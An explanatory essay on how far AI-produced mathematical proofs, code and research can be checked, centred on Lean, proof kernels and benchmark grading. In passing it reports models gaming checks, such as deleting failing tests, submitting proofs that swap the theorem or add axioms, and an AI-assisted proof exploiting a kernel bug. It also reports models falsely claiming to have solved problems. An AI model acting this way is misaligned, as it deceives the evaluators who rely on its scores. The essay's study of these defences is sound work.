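# How far AI work in mathematics, coding and open-ended research can be checked, and what that means for benchmarks

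## What does it mean to check an AI's work?

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and research reports, and someone has to decide whether the results are good. How hard that is depends on the kind of work. A computer can check every line of a proof written in a suitable formal language, and it can partly check a program by running it. Most research has no answer key, so experts have to judge it, or another AI model does so in their place.

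The difference matters a great deal for benchmarks, the tests that developers, customers and governments use to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Every model gets the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. But a benchmark can score only what its makers know how to check. Abilities that nobody can check with a reasonable amount of time and money tend to go unmeasured, even when people care about them a lot.

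### Why benchmark makers want cheap checking

*Empirical performance evaluations*, a customer guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that writing a benchmark's questions and reference answers is usually a one-off cost, while grading is a cost every time the benchmark is run. If 20 models each make four attempts at 500 questions, they produce 40,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, one expert would need more than 3,300 hours to grade them, which is over a year and a half of full-time work, and the next batch of models would need grading too. A program that compares answers with a key can grade all 40,000 in seconds.

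Such a program also gives the same answer the same mark every time, whoever runs it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies a similar standard to the tasks themselves, defining a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every purpose.

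Automated grading is convenient, but *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that choosing it pulls evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. They may set out to measure good scientific judgement and end up measuring recall of scientific facts, because facts are easy to mark. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

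### The answer, the steps and the task

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Final-answer grading, which scores only the result, gives full marks. Step checking, which judges each step of the reasoning, fails the pupil at the first line because striking out digits is not a valid operation. Striking out the fives in 15/54 would also give 1/4, but the correct value is 5/18.

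Grading only the final answer takes much less work than checking the reasoning, and it is often good enough. How strongly a correct answer indicates sound reasoning depends on the form of the answer. Bad reasoning rarely produces the right twelve-digit number, but a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time.

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database, so its "answer" may be a change in the world. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation is in the database.

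Checking an AI's answer or its steps assumes that the task was the right one, and it may not have been. Anthropic reports that in a simulated customer-service test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and reached a better solution for the customer. Under the test's scoring rule, this was a failure. The rule conflicted with the customer's interest, and inspecting the model's steps more closely would not have revealed the conflict. The same problem is routine in research, where an analysis can be free of errors and still answer a question that did not matter.

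### Verifiers and their mistakes

A verifier is any procedure, program or person that decides whether to accept a piece of work as correct. Examples include the answer key to a multiple-choice test and a referee for a scientific journal. A verifier judges the work against a specification, which is an exact statement of what the work must achieve, such as "return the same names in alphabetical order, keeping any duplicates".

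A false acceptance occurs when a verifier accepts work that is wrong. Suppose a test for the name-sorting program uses only lists that are already in order. A program that leaves the list unchanged will pass. A false rejection occurs when a verifier rejects correct work, as when a grading program accepts only "0.5" and marks "1/2" as wrong. Vague tasks also produce false rejections. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests looked in only one place.

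A verifier can accept bad work or reject good work. Avoiding just one of these errors is easy, since a verifier that rejects everything never accepts bad work, but keeping both rare is hard. False rejections are easier to notice. When a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. A false acceptance raises no such suspicion because it is scored as a success.

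Programs are inexpensive verifiers, but they can fail to recognize correct answers in an unexpected form. For free text, benchmark makers often use a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's work, for instance by comparing an essay with a reference answer and returning "pass" or "fail". A model judge can handle varied wording, but its verdict can change from one run to the next, and it has to be calibrated against human graders. Human experts remain the standard of comparison, but they are slower and more expensive.

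Judges of either sort usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for a literature review might give two points for identifying the largest clinical trial and one more for reporting its size correctly. Rubrics make verdicts more consistent, but a fault that the rubric's writer did not foresee may not lower the score.

Even a verifier that never errs can produce a misleading score if the benchmark's problems or solutions were in the model's training data. This is called contamination. For example, a model trained on the published solutions to a mathematics olympiad can then be tested on the same olympiad. The verifier correctly accepts its right answers, but the score no longer measures the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Keeping the questions or the answers private reduces the risk.

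### Finding a solution and checking one

Around 1960 the mathematician Carl Pomerance, then in high school, had five minutes in a contest to factor 8,051, that is, to find smaller whole numbers whose product it is. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls how it went. The plain method is to try one divisor after another: 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The search can stop at about 90, because 90 × 90 is 8,100 and two factors above 90 would overshoot. Even a solver who tries only prime numbers has 24 candidates to get through, and the one that works, 83, is the twenty-third. Pomerance felt sure there was a clever way, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The clever way was this:

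8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Checking the answer takes one multiplication, whether the solver found it by trial division, by the trick with squares or by luck. Pomerance says that factoring in general can rely on methods that no theorem guarantees to work, because a claimed factor is so easy to check. This makes factoring very attractive for a benchmark, since the verifier can ignore the method.

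The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors grows with the size of the number. In 1994 Pomerance's algorithm, the quadratic sieve, factored a 129-digit number that a magazine column had once estimated would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. Multiplying the two factors to check the result takes roughly 4,000 single-digit multiplications, which is about a day's work with pencil and paper and a fraction of a second for a computer.

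The difference in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one is called the generator–verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the psychology of memory, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "law" is that the easier a task is to check, the more easily AI can learn it.

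Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of the idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the problem is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the evidence is the factor 83.

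The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

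P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, while NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most researchers expect that they are not. If they were, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem with a formal proof that is not too long, as Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

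The gap between the time needed to solve a problem and the time needed to check a solution can shrink without closing. Researchers had long conjectured that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how an OpenAI proof refuted this in October 2026. The new algorithm beats the conjectured limit, but its guaranteed running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, whereas checking a proposed solution takes a single pass through the formula.

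### Is checking always easier?

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that NP is a biased sample for judging whether checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. The post calls it "rather a less impressive claim" to say that checking is easier in NP, because NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

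The post's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do. Checking is harder, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one, partly because a question may have many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that producing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, since the producer needs only one. The verifier has to judge whether any answer it receives is right or wrong, including borderline cases.

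One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the borderline cases were harmless. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall may not be able to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but can ask for a taller one. A customer who receives a program that may or may not halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. People do this all the time. They put up with rejecting a lot of good work to avoid accepting bad work, and this works as long as some good work is also easy to check.

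The reply to this argument was that it overlooks the adversary. A verifier must cope with every possible input, and a producer who wants to get bad work through will search for inputs on which it fails, including those that also fool the person behind the verifier. On this view, peer review seems easier than writing a paper only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The adversary can also be an AI model. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways models score highly without solving the task, such as deleting tests they fail.

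Another reply is to divide the labour. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has pointed out is much easier. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly argues that if one model writes the code and another reports possible bugs, a human only has to judge the reports. This helps, but only to a degree, because, as another commenter on LessWrong objected, confirming a hundred bugs does not show that there are no more. A single input that triggers a bug is enough to show that the bug exists, but the claim that a program has no bugs covers every input, and in general no evidence that short will support it.

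The most useful reply in the thread points out that the halting example left out the evidence. In NP, the verifier receives evidence along with the answer. Someone who submits a program and says that it halts should therefore also submit a proof, and the verifier may refuse any proof that is too hard to follow. Another commenter gives the example of multiplying two large primes. The multiplication is easy, but a stranger who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Confirming this is much easier if the producer also supplies the two primes. The number 8,051 is a small case of this.

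The counterexample refutes the slogan, but it only shows that a bare answer can be impossible to check. Work that comes with evidence is much easier to check, so the practical question is whether the producer can supply that evidence. Mathematics has the best format for it, the formal proof, in which every step follows a fixed rule of logic and a program such as Lean can check them all. Even then, a human still has to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 noted in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article about a 73,000-line Lean proof. Software rarely comes with a proof. Instead, it comes with unit tests, small programs that run part of the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Research often lacks even an exact specification, and experts may disagree about what a complete answer would contain.

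| Domain | What counts as a step | What can check it | What that check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | One inference from earlier lines | A proof checker, if the proof is formal; otherwise a mathematician or a model judge | With a proof checker, whether the formal statement is the intended theorem; with a human or model reader, subtle gaps in the argument |
| Software | One change to the code | Unit tests, or a programmer who reviews the change | With tests, behaviour on untried inputs and whether the code is easy to maintain; with review, bugs that the reader overlooks |
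| Open-ended research | A choice of question, method or source, or a conclusion from the evidence | An expert or a model judge, usually with a rubric; sometimes a repeat of the experiment | Faults outside the rubric, and whether the question was worth asking |

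## How does a computer check every step of a proof?

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and they leave out whatever an expert reader can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step, starting from a short list of assumptions called axioms and deriving everything else from them by fixed rules. One rule lets the author conclude B from "A" and "if A, then B". Another lets the author replace one side of a proven equation with the other. A computer can check whether a step follows such a rule by comparing symbols, which takes no mathematical insight.

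A person could in theory check every step by hand, but there are usually far too many, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. Lean's main library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of them instead of starting from the axioms.

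### A small proof, line by line

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. Suppose m and n are even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. Substituting gives m + n = 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b). So m + n is twice the whole number a + b, and is therefore even.

Here is the same proof in Lean:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
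    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement. `Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there is". The labels `hm` and `hn` stand for the hypotheses that m and n are even. The third line is the conclusion, and the proof follows the word `by`.

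Lean treats a theorem as a kind of function. The hypotheses are its inputs and the conclusion is the type of its output, as LambdaClass explains to programmers in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*. A type is a label such as "natural number" or "proof that m = 2a". The last six lines are instructions, called tactics, that Lean uses to build a single, fully explicit expression. Lean passes only this expression to the kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects a proof. The kernel checks that every part of the expression has the type required in that position.

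| Line | In words | What the kernel checks in the resulting expression |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | If m and n are even, so is m + n | The statement is well formed; for instance, it adds numbers to numbers |
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Take a number a with m = 2a | `hm` does assert that such a number exists, and the rest of the proof works for any such a |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | Take a number b with n = 2b | The same for `hn` and b |
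| `refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩` | Propose a + b as the number c | a + b is a natural number, and the remaining lines supply a proof that m + n = 2(a + b) |
| `rw [ha]` | Replace m with 2a | `ha` is a proof of exactly that equation |
| `rw [hb]` | Replace n with 2b | `hb` is a proof of exactly that equation |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | Expand 2(a + b) into 2a + 2b | The library theorem on multiplying out brackets gives this equation, and both sides now match |

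If the author had proposed a × b instead of a + b, Lean would have reported an error at the last line. An author who is stuck can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, but it records the gap as an extra axiom. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, and the gap will appear there, as the course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* point out.

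### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Lean is a large program, and some of its tactics run elaborate searches, but this code doesn't have to be free of bugs. If a tactic goes wrong or an AI model writes nonsense, the resulting expression breaks a rule and the kernel rejects it. A false proof can get through only if the kernel has a fault, or something it runs on does, such as the compiler or the hardware. Someone who trusts the kernel can therefore rely on a million-line proof without reading it, as long as they know what the theorem states.

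Checking is also fast, because the kernel follows recorded steps and does not have to search for them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that one recent checker processes all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

Some mathematicians find this kind of trust unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he knows that a theorem is true only once he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a fair point about understanding, but a benchmark needs only a verdict on correctness, and the authority here is a program that anyone can inspect, rerun or replace.

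### Guarding against proofs that cheat

The reference manual for Lean distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a precaution. Whatever its intent, a model that has learned to get proofs accepted may find a trick that gets them accepted without proving anything.

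A submission can cheat in several ways without tampering with the kernel. It can prove an easier theorem under the same name, or keep the theorem's wording but change the definition of a term in it. It can add the desired result as an axiom. Lean can also run a submission's code while processing it, so the code can try to alter the files used in the check.

The standard defence is Lean's *Comparator*, a program that its developers built for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The person setting the problem writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` where the proof should be. The solver submits a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can change. Then it makes three checks:

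1. The theorem in the solution is identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
2. The proof uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones. A proof with a `sorry` in it fails here.
3. The kernel accepts the entire solution when Comparator replays it from the beginning. The user can ask for a second, independently written kernel as well.

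FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that requires formal proofs, uses Comparator to judge submissions. Comparator's guarantee depends mainly on the challenge file being trustworthy, the sandbox being secure and the kernel being correct.

It also weakens when the solver has to supply part of the statement. Suppose the challenge is to fill in X so that "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X" can be proved. The problem-setter wants "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the result in one line, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The proof passes every check without settling whether the hypothesis is true. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a human, for every problem of this type.

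### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, is formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November 2026 his blog, Xena Project, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a guide to claims that Lean has checked a theorem. It sets out four questions. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without an error? Does the proof use only accepted axioms? Does a second kernel also accept the proof? A computer can answer the last three, but the first usually needs a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

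Buzzard's own example is a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is easy to miss that this statement is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. The real theorem concerns positive numbers. Lean still accepts the faulty version as a meaningful statement, even though it is false.

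This slip makes the theorem impossible to prove, so a solver would lose credit unfairly but could not gain any. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with the condition that the sum of the primes minus the even number equals 0. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true, even though it is not Goldbach's conjecture. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the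 target exactly once.

A Lean expert can spot either mistake in a line or two of code. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain yet, and someone has to check those definitions too. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

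He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a classification theorem is true only if its list is complete, and if a definition of one of the groups on the list were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and unprovable. But the Goldbach example shows that some errors make a statement easier to prove, so a successful proof can't replace reading the definitions.

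An informal test of one website suggests that mismatches are also common in small projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the code proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that their pages left out, although what they proved was unchanged.

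### OpenAI's 722 papers

The largest case so far came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers covered 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

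Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 13%, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead a corollary from the same paper, though Buzzard considers that corollary impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, and it promised to add more formalizations later. The risk is that readers who see "checked in Lean" next to a paper will assume that the check covers its main result.

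OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A kernel catches this kind of mistake because an equation with a wrong sign no longer follows from the lines before it. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the papers with Lean code to fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the formal proof may not follow the argument in the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined it in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace the flawed step, so a successful check is little evidence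 that the written proof is correct.

The theorem can still be correct. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the formalization experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept the Navier–Stokes solution as correct, largely because of the Lean proof, but find the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They also report that many of the paper-and-code pairs in the October release differ in subtle or significant ways.

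Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Their result concerns a machine that must resolve every possible ambiguity in every possible text, so it doesn't stop a mathematician from reading one statement carefully. A benchmark can avoid most of the difficulty by fixing the formal statement in advance and scoring only the formal proof.

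### When the kernel itself is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive searches have found no exception.

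Kumar's proof did not contain one either. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), and a new version of Lean came out the same day. The bug was as serious as a kernel bug can be, since it let a malicious file get any theorem accepted. As Lean (2026) acknowledged in its release note, Comparator gave no protection, because it depends on the kernel.

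A second kernel is supposed to help here. Developers write it separately, often in another programming language, in the hope that it won't have the same bugs. The best-known one for Lean, nanoda, did not have this bug. But the version that was first used to recheck the Collatz proof was a week old and had a different bug, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had already fixed it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

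Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems use code outside the kernel to build complicated kinds of definition from a few simple principles, so a programming mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

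De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers the second point. An OpenAI researcher had helped search Lean's kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. So an independent checker adds protection if it is up to date. Paulson's first point still stands, and the developers have started to simplify the kernel.

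Since October 2026 Lean has also come with four additional kernels, or proof checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a contradiction. This is an example of formal verification of software, in which a proof covers everything a program can do. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee depends on that kernel, but a mistake in con-leche could now let a false theorem through only if the official kernel had missed it too. The compiler could still be faulty, so there is also a version of con-leche in another programming language, which uses a different compiler.

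These flaws do not seriously weaken the claim that a computer can check mathematical steps. The July bug was a programming mistake and left Lean's logic intact. In ordinary use, another part of Lean would have caught the faulty code before it reached the kernel, so users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. Unlike a referee's verdict, stored formal proofs can also be run through a kernel again after it is fixed, which shows whether any of them depended on the bug.

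Bugs in proof checkers are a greater risk to benchmarks than to mathematics as a whole. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture would attract experts within hours, whereas a false proof of an obscure problem might count towards a benchmark score for months. Models under test might also exploit bugs if that is easier than finding proofs. So far this worry is theoretical. In December 2026, Breitner, who follows these reports closely, wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (Breitner, 2026). By then mathematicians had used con-leche on the new AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

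### What formalization costs

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. The proof has about 500,000 lines, or roughly 100 per person per working day. When Buzzard began formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, he had £1 million for five years and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

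AI has changed this in little more than a year. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with an AI system, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In March 2026 the same company announced a formal proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions. In August, Claude worked largely on its own to produce the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). It proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the project.

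The line count somewhat exaggerates the achievement. Anthropic's technical report gives a total of 10.5 million lines without automatically generated boilerplate, and AI-written proofs tend to be long-winded. Math Inc.'s 24-dimensional proof shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 when it was tidied. But the theorem proved is the real one, and the proof has no gaps.

Buzzard checked the proof himself. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even there, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He reported in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that it also passed Comparator. Mathematically, he said, the work "tells us essentially nothing", since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right. He was impressed that thousands of pages of difficult mathematics could be formalized in 11 days, although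 he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

Ordinary mathematicians can now take on smaller projects. Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and describes himself as probably its worst student. He writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI systems had formalized his research papers correctly. Within a month of starting, he and a colleague had two joint papers formalized in Lean, and more than a dozen others in their field have since done the same.

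Avigad and colleagues warn that much of this code has little lasting value. The team behind an earlier, human-led project on sphere packing tried to clean up Math Inc.'s AI-generated code and decided it was better to throw it away and start again. Mathematicians want formal libraries that they can reuse and learn from, which a certificate of correctness alone does not provide. But a benchmark needs little more than the certificate, so ugly code is a problem only if it becomes too large to check. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels cannot cope with projects of that size.

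Reading the statement has not become easier at the same rate. Taylor still checks his by eye, and nobody seems to have checked the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem that way. A benchmark's statements need checking only once. This takes little work for a problem about whole numbers, which needs only definitions that Mathlib already has, but a great deal for something like the Hodge conjecture. A benchmark that requires formal proofs will therefore tend to draw its problems from the parts of mathematics that Mathlib already covers well.

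## How well can proofs in ordinary language be judged?

AI models do nearly all their reasoning in ordinary language, and no kernel can check a proof written that way. A reader has to fill in missing details, look up cited results, and know the field well enough to tell a routine step from a doubtful one.

A problem about weighted coins shows how this can go wrong. A total weight of 1 is divided among any number of coins, in any proportions, and each coin lands heads with probability p. When all the coins are tossed, the total weight of those that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided. The condition fails at p = 0.4, because with three coins of equal weight the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more land heads, and the chance of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

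*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 AI-written attempts at research problems. In two of them, different AI systems tried to prove that the rule holds whenever p is at most 1/3. Each proof relied on two lemmas, or intermediate results, which the system attributed to published papers that did not contain them. Expert referees found a counterexample to a lemma in one proof. In the other, even a slightly weaker version of a lemma would have proved a form of a conjecture that is still open. Another attempt failed because it used a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, a mistake that Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to find.

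### From single steps to whole proofs

One response is to split the reasoning into steps and judge them separately. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems. They trained a model on these labels to score new solutions. Choosing among many attempts at each test problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers. In 2024 the Qwen team at Alibaba published ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none.

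Step labels suit short solutions with a known answer. A longer proof can fail even if almost every line is true. One attempt collected by Abouzaid and his co-organisers proved a weaker theorem than the one posed. Another solved an easy case without visible errors, then used a single unjustified claim to conclude that the whole problem was solved. Newer studies therefore mostly have graders judge the whole proof.

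### Right answers, faulty proofs

Early mathematics benchmarks usually graded only final answers, as FrontierMath still does for its original problems, and models came to look very strong on them. In the competitions covered by *MathArena* (2025), the leading models often beat the top 1% of human contestants, but they scored below 25% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires proofs.

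In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) explain how they graded those proofs. They began testing models within hours of the problems' release, so that the first models could not have seen the problems in training. Eleven models eventually made four attempts at each of the six problems. The four graders had each been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each proof out of seven, using a marking scheme prepared in advance.

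Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 12.6 points out of 42, but it was released after the problems were public. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before then, averaged 10.3. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. Some called a crucial step "trivial" without proving it.

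The model QwQ was asked to find all the positive integers with a certain property. It correctly worked out that every even number has it, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. Such training can teach a model to produce a single boxed answer even when the problem calls for something else.

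USAMO problems are harder than most final-answer problems, so the low scores do not show how much of the gap comes from faulty proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, made a better comparison by scoring answers and proofs on the same problems. Over four weeks, 13 graders judged 5,062 AI-written proofs. For 112 problems with a final answer, they read only solutions whose answer was right. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

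Contest proofs soon stopped being hard for AI models. GPT-5.4 scored 95% (40 of 42 points) on the 2026 USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA. Three AI models graded the proofs this time, so the score is reliable only if they graded accurately.

MathArena has since retired its competition tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements based on recent research papers, none of which needs an expert to read every proof. One requires a final answer and another requires a Lean proof. In the third, BrokenArXiv, the model has to try to prove a claim that recent research has shown to be false. Any proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model claims to have one.

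GPT-6.1 Sol leads the three tests with an overall score of 80.6%. A year earlier, the top model, GPT-5, scored just under 20%. In the August edition of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, which is a big change from 2025. But this test measures honesty about failure, so someone still has to check the proofs of true statements.

### First Proof

The most thorough attempt to do this is First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. In February 2026 they released ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not yet published, and gave the public a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) called the problems an experiment, not yet a benchmark. There was no formal grading, only discussion on a message board.

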